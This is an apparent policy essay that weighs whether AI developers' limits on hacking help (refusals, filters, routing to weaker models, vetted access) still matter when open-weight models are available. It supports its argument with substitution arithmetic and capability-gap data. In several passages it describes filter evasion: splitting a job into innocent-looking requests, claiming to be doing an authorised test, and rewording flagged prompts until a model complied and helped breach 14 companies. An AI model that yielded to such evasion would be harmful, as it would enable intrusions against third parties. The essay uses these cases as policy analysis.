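# Can AI companies' restraint on hacking hold when open-weight and less restrictive models are available?

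## What AI companies withhold from hackers, and who does not

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and analyse software, which also enables them to find weaknesses in it and break into computers. Some of the companies that build these models limit help with cyberattacks by training the models to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring for abuse, or keeping their strongest models from the public. Here, "developer restraint" means any of these measures. Other developers publish capable models that anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines, where nobody monitors their use. The question is what restraint by some developers achieves when others do not practise it.

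A few years ago, it mattered little whether AI companies' restraint on hacking could hold. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), the models in common use in 2023 had limited hacking skill. By 2025, experimental agents, programs in which a model plans and runs commands by itself, could match junior penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced, but limited access to, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The paper lists a ransomware operation in July as the first documented one that a language model performed entirely.

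### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the mistake to break in. Defenders and attackers both start by searching for vulnerabilities, which is why security people call the work dual-use. Their later work also overlaps, because defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a repair holds, while attackers read published repairs to learn where the flaw was. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A tester could use that exploit to check whether an office's machines are safe, and a thief could use it to break into machines whose owners have not yet updated them.

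Security researchers argued about what to withhold long before AI. Happe and colleagues recount the dispute between full disclosure, where researchers publish a flaw at once to force the vendor to act, and responsible disclosure, where they warn the vendor privately and publish after the flaw is fixed. They also recount how the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states, added intrusion software to its list of controlled goods in 2013. Researchers and major vendors protested because the rule hindered ordinary work such as sharing findings across borders. The United States declined to implement the text as written, and the eventual version allowed benign security work.

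Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its public model, Claude Fable 5, into four groups. It tries to block ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems for everyone, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in this group. It intends to allow secure coding, log analysis and patching. Between these are a low-risk group, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and a high-risk group, which includes exploit development, penetration testing and moving from machine to machine inside a network. For the high-risk group, the right response depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which is rarely clear from the text of a request. A developer that cannot tell must either turn away honest professionals or help some criminals.

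Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, and to block searches for those that only Fable could identify. Anthropic therefore withholds less under this rule each time another developer releases a better model.

### The layers of restraint

Developers stack several safeguards, as measures against misuse are called, because each one fails some of the time.

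The innermost layer is the trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A trained refusal needs no server or staff, but it works only if the model can recognise harm from the conversation alone and the parameters stay as the developer left them. Users can also bypass it with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks.

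The filters around a model, usually called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A filter works only if all traffic passes through it, so the developer, or someone it trusts, has to run the service. Someone also has to decide how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, it made that margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Even so, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could produce the same results, but the company still trained a new filter. It stops the technique more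 than 99% of the time but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

An attacker can get past a filter by splitting a job into requests that each look innocent. Only someone who reads the record afterwards will notice the pattern and close the account, so monitoring depends on keeping records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who reach the models through other companies' platforms. Accounts must also be hard to replace, because a ban does little to stop someone who can sign up again in five minutes under another name.

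A newer method is to route risky requests to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it gave the public the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which it reserved for a small group of defenders. If Fable's filters detect a request about offensive hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The filters also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and Anthropic said that all these switches together occurred in under 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the harmless question "What is protein?" triggered a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the same routing for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic may also send flagged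 cyber requests from Opus 5 and 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Customers who build on the models through Anthropic's API have to set up the switch themselves; otherwise the flagged request stops.

Routing requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, because a defender whom the filter wrongly flags still gets a competent answer. It works only if the filter detects the request, the developer controls the server, and the weaker model is safe enough to answer. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

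The outermost layer is restricted release, in which the developer decides who may use a capability at all. Anthropic began this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders. By June more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme that gives vetted defenders capabilities withheld from the public. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a tool for spotting affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group,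 wrote a program for attacking live targets and tried it on the vulnerable test server. OpenAI trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

Both companies have since expanded this into tiers. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to join its lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Red, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, is for approved organisations. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can enter only the lowest. The middle tier, for professionals who attack systems with the owners' permission, requires background checks on staff and proof of a track record. The highest, for tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, involves a review conducted with the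 US government.

OpenAI writes that for restricted release to work, a developer needs confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Passports and business registers help establish who the user is, but authorisation is much harder to check remotely. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so it relies a good deal on the applicant's word and on later monitoring.

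A developer can give customers the results of a model's work without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert, with no way to ask for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar restriction for security firms, which may use its cyber models on a client's behalf but may not pass on the access. A developer can also hold a model back entirely for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

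### What publication undoes

Nearly all of this assumes a closed model, one that people can use only through services its developer controls. An open-weight model's parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone with sufficient hardware can run it locally. A downloaded copy has no filter unless the user installs one. The developer receives no record of its use, has no account to ban, and cannot redirect requests to a weaker model. Vetting users is also pointless, because anyone can copy the file.

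Publishing a model immediately removes the safeguards outside the model itself. The downloaded copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to remove that refusal. The retrained copy is called an uncensored version.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the Amazon finding. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off every user of both models. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the new filter in place. No developer could do that with a model people had already downloaded. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the code-security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "gating the frontier doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere" (a GPU is the type of chip that runs these models).

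### Who holds back, and how far

A single company may restrict some of its models more than others, so developers do not divide neatly into careful and careless. Even Anthropic's restraint is recent and uneven. The company says its earlier model Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block cyber requests. OpenAI relaxes refusals on some general models for Daybreak Blue users but keeps them in place on its strongest models, the Astra line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of advanced models, though most such efforts remain voluntary.

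The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it for any purpose. Other newcomers are harder to classify. SC Media also reports on 360 Security Technology in China and Sakana AI in Japan. The founder of 360 called its multi-agent system, Tulongfeng, "China's version of Mythos". Sakana's Fugu Ultra combines several models and switches to others when one becomes restricted, which the company advertises as a way to avoid the risk of export controls.

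Some intermediaries host other developers' models with few checks or resell access to closed models, which is presumably why OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell or relay their access. Alternatives are also easy to find on ordinary marketplaces. Happe and colleagues cite May 2026 figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, in which American companies accounted for over 52% and Chinese companies for more than 35%.

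States act as regulators, defenders and presumed sponsors of hacking. The US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June. Shortly after it lifted the controls, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, began scanning government systems with Mythos. Government red teams, which test their own side's systems by attacking them, can apply to Anthropic's programme, as can private firms. AI developers' abuse reports show that hacking groups with presumed state backing use commercial models to develop malware and study defences.

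### Three things a taboo could mean

Developers who hold back may hope that others will copy them until restraint becomes a norm (a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave) or even a taboo (a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the advantage). Biological weapons are a poor comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them for every state that has joined, so a company that refuses to help build one turns away no lawful customers. Hacking has many lawful customers, including penetration testers and governments, several of which openly maintain military hacking units. Another difference, which Happe and colleagues point out, is that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while an off-the-shelf language model costs next to nothing to start using. A taboo on AI help with hacking would therefore have to be more specific,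 and there are at least three candidates.

A policy of *no help with any offence* would mean refusing to write exploits for anyone, including soldiers and hired testers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI follows this policy, since both sell exploit development to vetted customers. Fable 5 comes close to it for the general public, but Anthropic presents that as a stopgap until it can better limit access to known good actors.

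The two companies' rules are closer to a norm of *no help with crime*. OpenAI forbids "cyber abuse", which includes dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. State hacking is harder to classify, because an intelligence service that breaks into a foreign ministry usually has its own government's permission but never the ministry's. OpenAI's terms limit Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. On a plain reading, that rules out such an operation, though a separate government contract could set other terms. Open-weight developers can also adopt the norm, but they have little means of enforcing it.

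The norm of *no public release of top capability* restricts who can use the strongest models, regardless of what they use them for. Anthropic followed it by withholding Mythos Preview from public release. Whom the norm covers depends on what "top" means. If it means the best model at the time, a developer that trails the leaders never breaks the norm, even if it releases a model more capable than one Anthropic thought too dangerous to release a year earlier. If it means a fixed level of skill, such as that of Mythos in April 2026, the norm applies to every developer that reaches that level. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to do so within six to twelve months.

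Releasing GLM-5.2 clearly breaks a rule against helping with any offensive hacking, because the model can find vulnerabilities for anyone who downloads it. Whether it breaks a rule against helping with crime depends on whether developers are responsible for uses they neither intend nor can prevent. The release did not break a ban on releasing the most advanced hacking capabilities, at least in mid-2026, when Dennison judged that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

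## When one company's restraint changes what an attacker can do

According to the substitution argument, restraint by some companies mostly inconveniences honest security testers rather than attackers. An attacker needs only one tool that works. If Claude refuses to write an exploit and a free model will write it, the attacker downloads the free model and loses perhaps an afternoon. Honest testers also lose time, and they are less willing to lie to get past a filter. Nobody can withdraw the free model once it is released, and a better one usually follows.

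### The case that the debate is moot

Tom Uren's newsletter article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) applied the argument to Anthropic's restrictions that June. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. Uren inferred that the agencies no longer expected to keep offensive AI away from criminals, and he agreed with them.

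His evidence on substitutes is an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The evaluation found Kimi competitive with both on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Uren also describes a hacker whose working files reached the research group OALABS. The man used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was no expert, and he revealed his name and LinkedIn profile by editing his CV on the hacked server he attacked from. His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the rest, from finding exposed services to writing exploits and collecting data. He told the models he was working on an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time,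 he reworded the request less aggressively and got what he wanted. Uren thinks the same man could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine.

He concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and that they should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own systems and those of companies.

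Uren claims that substitutes are good enough and that safeguards barely hinder attackers. These claims need different evidence. The OALABS case bears mainly on the second, because the hacker had no reason to switch to an open-weight model and never did. Anthropic says that even Opus 4.6, a later model than the one the hacker used, had nothing that blocked cyber requests, so we can infer little about the filters on Fable 5 from how easily he got his requests through. Uren takes the case to show only that a request does not reveal the user's intent, not that safeguards fail. He also concedes that open-weight models cannot yet run a whole campaign unaided, and that for now they mostly speed up people who know what they are doing.

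### Putting numbers on substitution

A small model keeps the two claims apart. Let V(A) be what an attacker would gain from the restricted model if nothing stood in the way, and let b be the cost of getting past its safeguards, including the time it takes and the risk of detection. V(S) is the gain from the best substitute, c is the cost of switching to it, and V(0) is the gain without any AI. The attacker picks whichever option pays best, so restraint costs them

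loss = V(A) − max{V(A) − b, V(S) − c, V(0)}

A little rearranging gives

loss = min{b, V(A) − V(S) + c, V(A) − V(0)}

The rearranged version is easier to read. The attacker's loss is the smallest of three amounts: the cost of beating the safeguards, the substitute's shortfall plus the trouble of switching, and everything that AI adds to the attack. (The formula assumes that the restricted model is the best tool around. If the substitute were better even after switching costs, the attacker would use it anyway and restraint would cost them nothing.)

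The numbers in this table are invented. In every row b is 60, c is 5 and V(0) is 20.

| Situation | Gain after beating the safeguards | Gain after switching | Gain without AI | Loss from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model at 100, substitute at 70 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 35 |
| Substitute reaches 100 | 40 | 95 | 20 | 5 |
| Restricted model moves on to 130 | 70 | 95 | 20 | 35 |
| As in the top row, but every developer holds back | 40 | none | 20 | 60 |

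At the start, the attacker switches to the substitute and gains 65 instead of 100, a loss of 35. Once the substitute catches up, the attacker loses only the 5 it takes to switch. If the restricted model has meanwhile improved to 130, the loss is 35 again. If every developer had restricted its models from the start, with safeguards as hard to beat as the first company's, the attacker would have had to get past them and would have lost 60.

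Restraint by some developers therefore delays each new capability for an attacker who relies on substitutes. The length of the delay depends on how far the substitutes trail the frontier. These delays do not add up over time, and the attacker still grows more capable. Between the top row and the third row, the attacker's gain rises from 65 to 95. Without restraint it would have risen to 130, so restraint helps, but a victim who compares one year with the next will see only that attacks have become worse.

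The lead also lasts only as long as the best restricted models keep improving. A company that withheld its best model and then stopped improving it would soon be back in the second row.

Universal restraint would take time to work, because models already published would remain available. In the top row's example, if every developer stopped releasing open weights, the attacker would still have the old substitute, worth 70, and the loss would stay at 35. The loss would reach 60 only when the restricted model had improved to 125. At that point, beating its safeguards would leave the attacker with 65, the same as using the old substitute. Some open-weight developers began to hold back in 2026, but by this arithmetic the effect on attackers would come later.

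In the top row, strengthening the safeguards by raising b from 60 to 200 changes nothing, because this attacker wouldn't try to bypass them anyway. Lowering b to 3 reduces the loss to 3 in every row, whatever the other developers do. If the OALABS hacker's experience were typical, b would be close to zero and the quality of open-weight models would hardly matter. The substitution argument becomes important only once a company's safeguards are hard enough to bypass that an attacker would rather use another model.

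A fair reply to Uren appears later in his own newsletter, where he discusses Operation Endgame, an international police effort against criminal malware services. The police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that delivers other malware, in May 2024, and it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. Uren still thinks the raids are worthwhile, because criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding and come to distrust one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. A leading developer's restraint can set attackers back temporarily in the same way. But while police can seize a rebuilt server, nobody can seize a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so restraint sets attackers back again only if the most capable models improve.

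### Which attackers the numbers describe

The table follows a single attacker. Real attackers differ in all five quantities, and an average over them would hide most of what matters.

Someone who breaks into small firms through flaws that have been public for years needs only a competent model from last year, so V(A) and V(S) are both, say, 50. Restraint reduces their gain by 5, the loss from switching. That loss is still 5 after the frontier has moved to 130, because they have no use for the extra skill. Uren calls this "workaday hacking", and he is largely right about it. By contrast, a group that looks for unknown flaws in well-defended systems would gain 100 from the best restricted model but only 30 from the substitute. With the other numbers as before, its best option is to work to get past the safeguards, and the same policy reduces its gain by 60.

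*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists six ways in which attackers differ: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Most of these map onto the formula. A skilled attacker gains more without AI and gets more out of a mediocre model, and both reduce the loss from restraint. Money and infrastructure lower c, since the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. An attacker with a time horizon of years can wait for the substitute to improve, but a criminal who needs cash this month cannot. Zhang criticises developers for often leaving such assumptions unstated when they test a model for misuse. Most claims that restraint works, or that it is useless, also fail to specify which attackers they mean.

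The model also measures the attacker's gain and does not directly measure harm. Losing 35 out of 100 may not prevent anything, since the attacker still has 65 to gain. But attacks also have other drawbacks, such as labour and the risk of prison. If these are equivalent to a loss of 70, an attack that was worth making with the restricted model is not worth making with the substitute until the substitute reaches 100. A modest loss can therefore stop some attacks completely while others still go ahead.

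Attackers also don't know b in advance, although the table assumes they do. They find out by trying, and a ban or an arrest may come weeks after the request that caused it. Measuring how much time and effort switching takes requires evidence from actual attacks, which the formula cannot supply.

### Dikes on uneven ground

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, circular island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful resident determines how safe the whole island is. Hirshleifer called this flood protection a weakest-link public good. A public good protects or serves everybody, whether or not they paid for it. With ordinary public goods, contributions add up, and people tend to contribute too little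 because they are tempted to let others pay. Hirshleifer found that this shortfall is considerably milder in the weakest-link case, because residents who skimp lower the protection of the whole island, including their own.

Attackers can turn to whichever developer's model is most useful to them, and that depends on the model's skill as well as its safeguards. A lenient model that can barely hack is of little use. The formula therefore adds the model's shortfall in skill to the cost of using it, and the attacker chooses the model with the lowest total. For the attacker in the table's top row, the total is 60 for the restricted model and 35 for the substitute, so the attacker uses the substitute. The weakest developer is the one whose combination of skill and leniency helps attackers most, and it need not be the one with the fewest safeguards.

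Hirshleifer's hopeful result about voluntary effort applies poorly to AI companies. In his example, a resident who neglects the dike is flooded along with everyone else. A company that publishes a capable model gains users, reputation and perhaps national favour, while the harm from the resulting break-ins falls mostly on strangers, so it has only a weak incentive to restrain itself. A less encouraging part of his analysis does apply, which is that once one stretch of the dike is low and likely to stay low, the neighbours have little reason to keep theirs high.

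Attackers also differ in what they can use instead of a restricted model. Some lack the hardware for a large open-weight model, some have never heard of the lenient service, and some need skills that only the restricted model has. One company's restraint still limits these attackers. Economists use the term "weaker-link" for goods of this kind, where the lowest contribution matters most but higher ones still count. That seems the better description of restraint on hacking, and it explains why one attacker can lose 60 while another loses 5.

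### When the most confident developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a different difficulty in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their scenario, several people all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. Each judges separately whether the action would do good, and may be wrong. The action happens whenever the most optimistic of them approves, so it happens more often than it should.

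The risk that at least one developer mistakenly publishes a model grows quickly with the number of developers able to do so. Suppose that publishing a certain model would be a mistake and that each developer able to publish one like it has a 10% chance of misjudging this. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty, it is about 88%, even though each developer's chance of misjudging is still 10%.

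Publishing weights fits this description well because one release is enough and nobody can undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observed in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish openly while another freely published a comparable one after minimal evaluation. No common standard existed for deciding when a release was safe.

The assumption of shared aims fits less well. Open-weight developers may publish because they want market share, because their government favours it, or because they believe in openness and accept that some crime will result. Better judgement would not change their decision, since by their own standards they have not made a mistake. Some developers may not have assessed the risks at all, at least in public. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment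 against its own safety framework. The curse also describes a single decision about whether to release, whereas hacking skill improves gradually over a long series of models.

As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to what the others have decided instead of acting on its own estimate alone. A developer about to publish a model as skilled as Mythos would then count Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public as evidence against publishing. How much it should count is debatable, as the developer may suspect commercial motives. If most developers judged that publication helps defenders more than attackers, the same principle would give the cautious company a reason to reconsider.

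### Marginal risk

A company deciding what to do can consider its own model's marginal risk, which Zhang defines as the degree to which introducing a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. Zhang takes the idea from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people were blaming open models for harms that web searches and other existing tools already made possible. They found the research of the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Their demand for a comparison was reasonable, but models could do much less then.

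In the substitution model, the marginal risk of removing a company's safeguards equals the attacker's loss from having them in place. Removing them gives the attacker 35 more in the table's top row, but only 5 more after the substitute has caught up. Since safeguards also block some honest work, a company might sensibly decide that preventing a gain of 5 doesn't justify keeping them. Anthropic's plan to let Fable 5 look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find follows much the same reasoning.

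How much one company's restraint matters depends on what attackers can already do with other companies' models, and that baseline keeps moving. Ten releases might each add 5 to what attackers can do. Each would pass a test that only requires the addition to be small, but together they add 50. Companies' expectations about each other can cause the same problem faster. Suppose two companies hold equally capable models, each worth 100 to an attacker, minus 60 for the effort of getting past its safeguards. The first company to remove its safeguards raises the attacker's gain from 40 to at least 95, and the second then adds at most 5. If each is convinced that the other will go first, both can call their own marginal risk negligible and remove their safeguards, which leaves the attacker with a gain of at least 95.

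A fixed baseline avoids this, and company frameworks use one in places. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, tracks a danger only if it is new compared with existing tools. It gives the tools available in 2021 as an example, and that baseline stays the same whatever a rival publishes. But when OpenAI's safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models from other developers and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The safeguards a model needs can therefore depend partly on competitors' models, even if it is still dangerous by the fixed standard.

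### What the companies have written down

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At "Critical", a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

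The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was a focus of criticism when the framework came out.

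Under the clause, a competitor's open-weight release at the High level would almost automatically count as a release without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would then mean very little, since nearly any filter is more protective than a refusal that users can train away. The condition about overall risk would still restrain OpenAI. That condition would also have to stop OpenAI from loosening its rules for a Critical model in response to a rival's High model, because the clause refers to a "capability area" rather than a level.

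In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would expand to cover training as well as release.

Anthropic went further than adding an exception clause and, on 24 February 2026, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that contains no unilateral commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, recounts that the first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according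 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the reason more fully. The earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what others did, but society faces the combined risk from all models. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

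Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. Both promises apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is level with it, but it says it would still strongly consider a pause. By November it had paused general releases.

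Anthropic must also meet procedural requirements when it argues from marginal risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that affected its decision and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it in addition to the company's executives.

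The February change matters less for hacking than the headlines might suggest, because the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their operators, and automated research, and none is specific to cyberattacks. The filters on Fable 5 and the tiers for vetted testers came after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and they rest on other decisions. Anthropic's argument about pausing does not fully apply to them either. A company that stops training falls behind, but it can filter exploit requests and keep training, although it loses some customers.

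### How matching can ratchet downward

Suppose two companies, North and South, both adopt a clause like OpenAI's, and their safeguards score 80 and 60 out of 100, respectively. (Again, the numbers are invented.) If North releases a model comparable to South's, the clause lets North lower its safeguards to 61. South is already the less protective of the two, so the clause doesn't let it go lower. The process stops there, and an attacker who could already use South's model has gained almost nothing.

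Now suppose both start at 80, but each sees the other as ten points weaker than it is. This is an easy mistake to make, because a company knows all of its own unpublished safeguards and few of its rival's. North sees South at 70 and drops to 71. South sees North at 61 and drops to 62. North then sees South at 52 and drops to 53, and South follows by dropping to 44. At every step, the company that moves wrongly believes that it is still one point more protective than its rival and that attackers already had an easier option. In fact, each move makes that company the weaker of the two and opens a route for attackers that did not exist before.

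OpenAI's conditions address this. Rigorous confirmation and shared information would remove the ten-point error, and a public announcement gives outsiders a chance to object before the next company reacts. Whether these conditions are enough depends on how well one company can measure another's protections. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. Safeguards are also hard to compare, because one company may have better filters and the other stricter identity checks, and each can honestly rank itself first.

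OpenAI's clause specifies when the company may lower its safeguards but does not require it to raise them again if the competitor improves. Anthropic's remaining commitments are mostly about raising safeguards. For example, if a competitor introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay. Anthropic has no explicit rule for lowering its safeguards to match a competitor's, but it no longer promises to meet a minimum standard before proceeding.

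Both companies would reply that they cannot fix this alone. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, also proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. An outside examiner who could inspect both North and South would correct the error that leads them to lower their standards.

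An open-weight competitor poses the opposite problem. Anyone can download and test its model, so North and South would know exactly how low the third company's safeguards are. Each new release could give them a reason, based on accurate information, to lower their own.

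## How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking

In the substitution model, one company's restraint holds an attacker back only while the free alternatives are worse. The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on the same tests. To measure it, a tester gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, finds the earliest closed model that did equally well, and counts the months between the two release dates. Most of the published figures come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and from the research group Epoch AI and the security company Irregular.

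At the end of 2025, open-weight models were behind closed ones. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November. On Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, it scored 40.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5, which was three months older, scored 73.5. On CVE-Bench, where a model attacks web applications through known flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 and GPT-5 scored 65.6.

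### AISI's estimate of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the institute's first public estimate of this gap. It covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need up to ten years, and 8 need more than that. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

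GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from an initial foothold, to test whether it can combine skills. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released.

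AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI trusts the results from cyber ranges less than those from narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges and because a model that stalls on one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

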